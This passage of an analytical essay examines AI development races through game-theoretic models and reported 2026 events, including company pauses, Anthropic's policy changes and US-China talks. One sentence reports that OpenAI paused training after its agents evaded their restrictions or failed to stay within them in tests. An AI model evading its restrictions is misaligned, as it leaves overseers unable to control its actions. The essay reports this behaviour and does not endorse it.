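- A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins. At e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2, which means that skill can raise a team's score by at most twice as much as dropping every precaution would.

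| Chance of disaster | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity raises the risk because a team that hates losing will accept more danger to win. More teams usually raise it too, because each team is less likely to win if it takes full precautions. The risk falls as skill becomes more important, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage.

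Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's skill. The best team then wins with a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in skill over the second team. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3. If the best team were more cautious, the second team could gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. At e = 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, because the second team is less desperate to win. Teams that don't know how close the race is choose a safety level that suits an average race, and can't lower it when the race is close.

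### A game with two developers

A simpler game shows when a developer would rush. Two equally skilled developers, A and B, each choose whether to work carefully or rush. The risk of disaster is 5% if the winner worked carefully and 20% if it rushed. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one rushes, it wins 80% of the time. The payoffs are the same as in the model above, but the probabilities are invented.

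If A rushes and B is careful, for example, A wins and succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. B wins and succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, in which case A gets 1 − e. A's average payoff is therefore 0.64 + 0.19(1 − e), or 0.83 − 0.19e.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's average payoff | e = 1 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.95 − 0.475e | 0.475 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
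| Rush | Careful | 0.83 − 0.19e | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Careful | Rush | 0.83 − 0.64e | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Rush | Rush | 0.80 − 0.40e | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

At e = 1, each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and get 0.40 each, although each would have got 0.475 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. When e is below 0.125, each developer does better by being careful, whatever the other does. When e is between 0.125 and about 0.42, each does best by copying the other.

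Trust matters most in this middle range. At e = 0.2, A should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 22% chance that B will be. That threshold rises to 55% at e = 0.3 and 92% at e = 0.4. In this range, an inspector who could show each developer what the other was doing might be enough to stop the rush. At e = 1, an inspector alone would not help, because A would rush even if it knew that B was being careful. The developers would need an agreement with penalties. Below e = 0.125, they would not need an inspector.

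*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, each economy's security depends on its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula contains no term for a disaster, so pausing alone can only make an economy less secure. The conclusion that both will race therefore depends on the assumption that governments would ignore a disaster that also hit them.

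### What if disaster is worse than losing?

In the game above, disaster is never worse than a rival's victory, which seems wrong if disaster could mean human extinction. Suppose instead that a developer values its own win at 1, a rival's win at 0 and a disaster at −d. Whatever the rival does, rushing is the better choice if d is below about 1.4, and being careful is better if d is above 7. Between those values, each developer again does best by copying the other.

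Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar pattern in a more detailed model of two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. If the states fear a loss of control enough, pausing is in both their interests. If they fear it less, they need to trust each other to pause, and if they fear it less still, both race. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain. The authors assume that a pause removes the risk completely, which favours their conclusion. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

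In their model, a state with a clear lead may pause while the one behind keeps racing, since the leader has room to be careful and the follower sees a chance to overtake. This doesn't happen in the simple game, where the developers are equally skilled. People seem to behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who were behind tended more towards unsafe development. Participants also responded to what their opponent had done before. The risks in an experiment are imaginary, so this is only modest evidence about how companies or governments would act.

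*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that fear of a catastrophe does not deter anyone, however bad it would be. Because the catastrophe would hit both sides, it cancels out when each compares its options. In the simple game, if B is rushing anyway, A's care lowers the risk of disaster only from 20% to 17%, so the disaster has to be very bad before A will give up its chance of winning. If A's care made no difference, the size of the disaster would drop out of A's decision. Fear of catastrophe therefore restrains developers only if they believe their own choices affect the risk, and those who think a rival will cause the disaster anyway have little reason to hold back.

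### A race without a finish line

All of these games end when somebody wins. A real race to AGI might not have such a clear end, because developers have no agreed test for AGI and could always claim that a rival had not reached it. Repeated races would add to the risk. Five rushed races in a row, each with a 20% risk of disaster, would bring a 67% chance of at least one disaster, and even five careful ones would bring a 23% chance. On the other hand, a developer that expects more races has less to fear from losing this one. Roussel and colleagues also find that moderate uncertainty about whether the goal is reachable makes a pause easier to sustain, because neither side can be confident that sprinting would succeed.

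In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model a race with no finish line. Two companies keep developing their technology until they choose to stop or a disaster ends the industry.

A company gains by continuing to work on AGI as long as the growth in its profits outweighs the added danger. If another month of work would raise all its future profits by 3% and carry a 1% risk of disaster, it continues whatever its rival does. If the month would instead raise those profits by 1% and carry a 3% risk, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too.

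When each company can see immediately whether the other has stopped, both stop at a definite point, though possibly later than a monopolist would. Racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium if each company learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each suspects that the other is the kind that never stops. With very little trust, it is the only equilibrium. Faster monitoring does not always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can lead each company to wait until it has seen the other stop.

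In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the companies can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster is possible whenever the leading company's technology gets ahead of that research. The companies race if the danger is low, but if it is high they keep pace with safety research without any government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

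The danger may have to be quite high before both companies would gain from slowing down. If their profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 6% if they kept pace with safety research, the model's formulas imply that racing would have to carry a risk equivalent to more than about 4% a year. Most people would want them to slow down at a much lower risk, but the companies in this model count only their own lost profits.

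Pacing is also harder if companies can hide their newest systems, because one of them can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that races are more dangerous when teams know how skilled their rivals are, but in their model each team chooses its safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk a team takes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other over time, so each has a reason to hold back if the other will see it pull ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which would make such restraint harder.

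### Does there have to be a race?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could help to create one. In the two-developer game with e = 0.3, a developer that is 60% sure its rival will be careful should be careful too, but it should rush if speeches about a race lower its confidence to 50%. Its rival can then point to the rush as proof that the speeches were right. Such talk may also increase enmity. Raising e from 0.1 to 0.5 changes a developer's best choice from always being careful to always rushing. However, this objection to race talk is much weaker if the developers already see each other as enemies, since they would rush anyway.

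Another objection is that racing for security may leave a state less secure. According to Roussel and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race increases the danger of both a war between great powers and a loss of control over AI, and that rational states should therefore see it as a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is strongest if governments believe that a decisive lead is possible, because the state that is behind then has a reason to attack before its rival gains one. But a state may still race if it thinks its rival has not understood the danger.

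The threat of attack might instead prevent a race. Fudenberg and Koh note that *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how the United States and China might restrain each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. In the two-developer game at e = 1, if sabotage would leave a lone rusher with nothing, a chance of sabotage just over one in four would make being careful the best response to a careful rival. The threat works only if each side can detect the other's rush in time, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that an attack on a data centre starts a war.

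### The case for competing

People who want AI development to continue at full speed often argue that a pause would only help less scrupulous rivals. The American Enterprise Institute, which Roussel and colleagues quote, says that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The game supports part of this argument, since at e = 1 a developer does worst when it is careful while its rival rushes. However, the argument does not apply if rivals stop together.

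Speed also has benefits. Chan and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures years or decades earlier, and Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build itself could do enormous good in science and healthcare. The two-developer game leaves out these benefits because it counts a success as worth the same whenever it comes. If careful work took longer, two careful developers would still do better than two rushed ones unless the delay destroyed more than about 16% of the value of success. For someone who will die without a new treatment, a delay could destroy all of that value.

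Competition may also limit the power of any one developer. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government efforts to slow AI would mainly protect the leading companies. Chan and colleagues, who favour preparing ways to slow development, accept that a government could abuse them by holding back every company except a favourite.

More competitors can make a race safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the least skilled teams take risks if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Those teams are less likely to win when they face more competitors. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. This depends on skill mattering three times as much as in the earlier table, where adding teams made the race more dangerous.

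Some people who fear AGI think careful developers should therefore try to lead. Armstrong and colleagues' result for teams that know each other's skill partly supports them, because a larger lead lets the winner take more precautions. In the two-developer game, suppose B will rush whatever A does. The risk of disaster is 20% if A stays out, 17% if A joins and works carefully, and 8% if A is also so far ahead that it wins 80% of the time.

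The argument fails if B would have been careful on its own, because the risk without A would then have been 5%. If A's arrival makes B rush, the risk rises to at least 8%, even with A far ahead. If A then rushes to keep up, the risk reaches 20%. A developer that joins the race for the sake of safety is therefore assuming that its rivals would have rushed anyway, and once it has joined, nobody can check whether that assumption was right.

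## Are developers racing now?

OpenAI and Anthropic both started from the belief that others would build AGI whatever they did. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Tom's Hardware, reporting on emails from Musk's court case against OpenAI, wrote that DeepMind's success was probably one of the main reasons for founding OpenAI.

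A month later Altman proposed a laboratory that would "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", according to a trial exhibit described by The Verge (2026). In an email from that November, which OpenAI has published, he planned by-laws requiring the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might endanger humanity. The plan did not restrict what the laboratory could build. Competition for staff began almost at once. In December Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a large counteroffer, and suggested raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000.

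Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says they thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions had, perhaps starting within a decade, and weren't confident it would go well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he builds it anyway. He thinks how much danger AI poses depends on how carefully developers work, and that a careful company that succeeds can induce the others to copy it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practice attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it.

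Amodei admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, as he believes, the improvement in safety doesn't justify the faster race. Amodei's recruitment story is some evidence that companies copy one another's practices, but it doesn't show that the benefit of copying outweighs the harm of the extra speed. Worry about one developer had already helped to produce two more by 2021, and Musk founded another, xAI, in 2023.

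### Signs of a race

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. That was 77% more than in 2025, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. These companies are clearly in a hurry to build data centres, but the spending alone doesn't show that they are racing to AGI, because the same data centres run products that customers already pay for.

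The contest between models is also close. On Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, about once every seven weeks. No company has yet pulled away from the rest, though the theory of an intelligence explosion predicts that one eventually might. A developer with a lead of a few weeks has little time for extra precautions before a rival catches up.

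Anthropic's change of policy is better evidence of race dynamics. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what competitors did. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The lead changes so often that Anthropic might rarely have a significant one.

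This is what the theory predicts, because the developer's caution now explicitly depends on its rivals. Anthropic could reply that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take its place. Amodei had made a similar argument in his January essay "The Adolescence of Technology". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz read it as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless. Quartz noted that Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", and thought the essay was partly an attempt to position his company.

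### Pauses and calls to slow down

Some developers began to slow down in the summer. In July an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for slower development. In August OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI took these steps because its agents had evaded their restrictions or had not reliably stayed within them in tests.

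Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But he pointed out that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down or hold their positions. OpenAI lost time to pauses in August and September and gave up a planned product, but it kept competing. It released GPT-6 Astra between the pauses and has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

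On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He thought earlier proposals for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He was also worried that since about the summer AI had been speeding up its own development. His plan had three steps:

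1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, which would need ways to check compliance.

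In February Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone, and in his September essay Amodei asked everyone to slow down together. Someone who thinks developers are in a prisoner's dilemma could consistently support both. But Amodei's plan has a large exception. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that slowing down must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

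Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

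Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce the danger of criminals misusing a model, but it would do little to stop AI from speeding up AI research, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Companies would release fewer new products but continue to race.

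### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's limits

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge body of data. He said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the delay.

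The six-week delay is nearly as long as a company has typically held the lead on Epoch's index, so Anthropic could miss a period in the lead. But the delay is short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. He says Anthropic will extend it if security hasn't improved enough by January.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers this a small first step towards a speed limit. For legislation, he suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the UA.News article.

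The two waiting periods could have very different effects. Suppose a company trained a new frontier model every 60 days and couldn't start on the next one without using the previous one.

| Wait before research use | Time between models | Reduction in models per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 0% |
| 14 days | 74 days | 19% |
| 60 days | 120 days | 50% |
| 90 days | 150 days | 60% |

The real reductions would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. A 14-day wait is therefore probably too short to stop an intelligence explosion, though it would give the company time to notice problems with a model before relying on it.

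OpenAI published its proposal for limits on superintelligence a few hours after Amodei's essay. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people could still monitor what the models were doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word or piece of a word. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing between ten equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI will publish its own progress on this measure, although rivals could learn from it. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

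OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, and said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". This resembles the trust problem in the two-developer game. Shared measurements and outside evaluators would help, but OpenAI has not explained what should happen to a company that breaks the rules. Amodei proposes federal legislation that would let a regulator ban dangerous releases.

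A private agreement between competitors to slow development could also be illegal, because regulators might treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful.

### Is the restraint sincere?

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history. Amodei published his essay 11 days later. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers had dismissed even the September essay as marketing for the share sale, while others thought pacing was nowhere near enough.

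Slowing down may also save the companies money. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that each improvement in ability needs exponentially more spending, so investors can see a clearer route to profit if the companies stop spending billions on an endless race. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or wanting rules that would protect it from competitors. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, but Nvidia could sell fewer chips if companies built fewer new models.

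Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but that same day a broker recommended the shares and they joined an index that many funds follow, so the rise doesn't settle whether the delay hurt the company. The pauses are stronger evidence of sincerity than the essays are, because a rival could take advantage of the lost time, but outsiders can't tell how much faster either company would have moved without the pauses.

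### What governments are doing

President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto. In late September the Associated Press reported that he had promised the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". At a summit in Shenzhen in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, but added that "we have to watch it".

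These statements are less clearly about AGI than they sound. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* uses "SI", short for superintelligence, and explains that it is commonly known as AI. Trump's boast that America leads the world in superintelligence may therefore mean only that it leads in AI. He wants to win a competition with China, but it isn't clear that he sees AGI as the goal.

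On 29 September Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors could make the companies' safety promises more believable, as Amodei hopes his evaluators will. Published accounts don't mention a limit on how fast the companies can develop AI.

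Some members of Congress want much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI and that researchers would need to leave their "default path". He sounded much more worried than Zuckerberg had in September. Lotz expects the coming shift in power in Washington to matter, as calls for restrictions are growing.

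The United States and China also agreed in September to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the American aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in November, Bessent said the two had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this.

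An incident channel could stop an accident from becoming a war. But it wouldn't show either government what the other was training, so it would give them little of the assurance they would need to slow down together. The United States still restricts China's access to advanced chips, although it licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200.

Amodei wants to keep those restrictions while seeking China's cooperation on safety. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". The accusation is partly fair, since his plan is meant to preserve the American lead. He could answer that the United States can be careful only while it stays ahead. That argument may persuade Americans, but it gives China little reason to cooperate.

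### Do China's leaders want AGI?

The American case for racing assumes that China is racing too. Chinese policy partly supports that assumption. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest goal. Some Chinese companies have been clearer. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's aim, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path beyond AGI to superintelligence.

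The national plans put more emphasis on using AI widely. Xi told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI development should be oriented towards applications. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which covered industry, science, public services and consumer products. The plan called for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government that expected AGI to be decisive within a few years might instead set targets for computing power or model ability.

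The public evidence therefore suggests that China's leaders have mainly wanted wide use, while some of its companies want AGI. This isn't very reassuring, because the leaders could hide a larger programme or change their minds after seeing what American models can do. China's armed forces also want to make decisions faster than their enemies, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They could pursue this goal with systems far short of AGI.

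Alberto thinks China is so far behind that American companies could slow down without losing their lead. That is hard to reconcile with the May estimate that the best open models, many of them Chinese, trailed the leading closed ones by only four months. A six-week delay would use up more than a third of a four-month lead.

### AGI or ordinary competition?

Siegler lists AGI, recursive self-improvement, talent, the best models, and the highest benchmark scores among the things AI companies might be racing for. Companies in many industries compete for staff and hurry to release better products without expecting anyone to win decisively. To attribute the race to the goal of AGI, one has to find behaviour that ordinary competition doesn't explain.

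Developers seem to have reasons to race besides keeping customers. In 2015 Altman and Musk were planning OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory with no product or customers, and they wanted it to build general AI before Google did. Before they had anything to sell, Anthropic's founders likewise expected AI to transform society. The 14-day wait limits the use of new models in research while letting Anthropic go on selling the ones it has, and a company that feared only losing customers would have little reason to choose that restriction.

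Other behaviour looks much more like ordinary business. The four companies planning to spend $725 billion sell advertising, cloud computing, software and consumer goods, and AI can help with all of these. Google has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, one of its main rivals. That would be a strange choice if Google's leaders were sure that the first company to reach AGI would win everything, unless they saw the shares as insurance against losing. Amodei blames "commercial incentives" for the race to the bottom, and Altman and Brockman reject the idea of a race with a single winner. Anthropic and OpenAI both have an interest in sounding less dangerous, but their short, costly delays fit those statements better than they fit a belief that a six-week delay could permanently lose them the race.

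The goal of building AGI probably explains why OpenAI and Anthropic exist, and partly why investors give them so much money. Competition for customers and capital seems enough to explain most of the rush to release new models. The two motives are hard to separate, because a model that writes better code is both a better product and a better tool for building its successor. If competition for customers and capital is the main pressure, a law that slowed every company selling in the United States would remove much of the reason to hurry. It would do less to restrain anyone who believed a foreign rival was about to reach AGI first.
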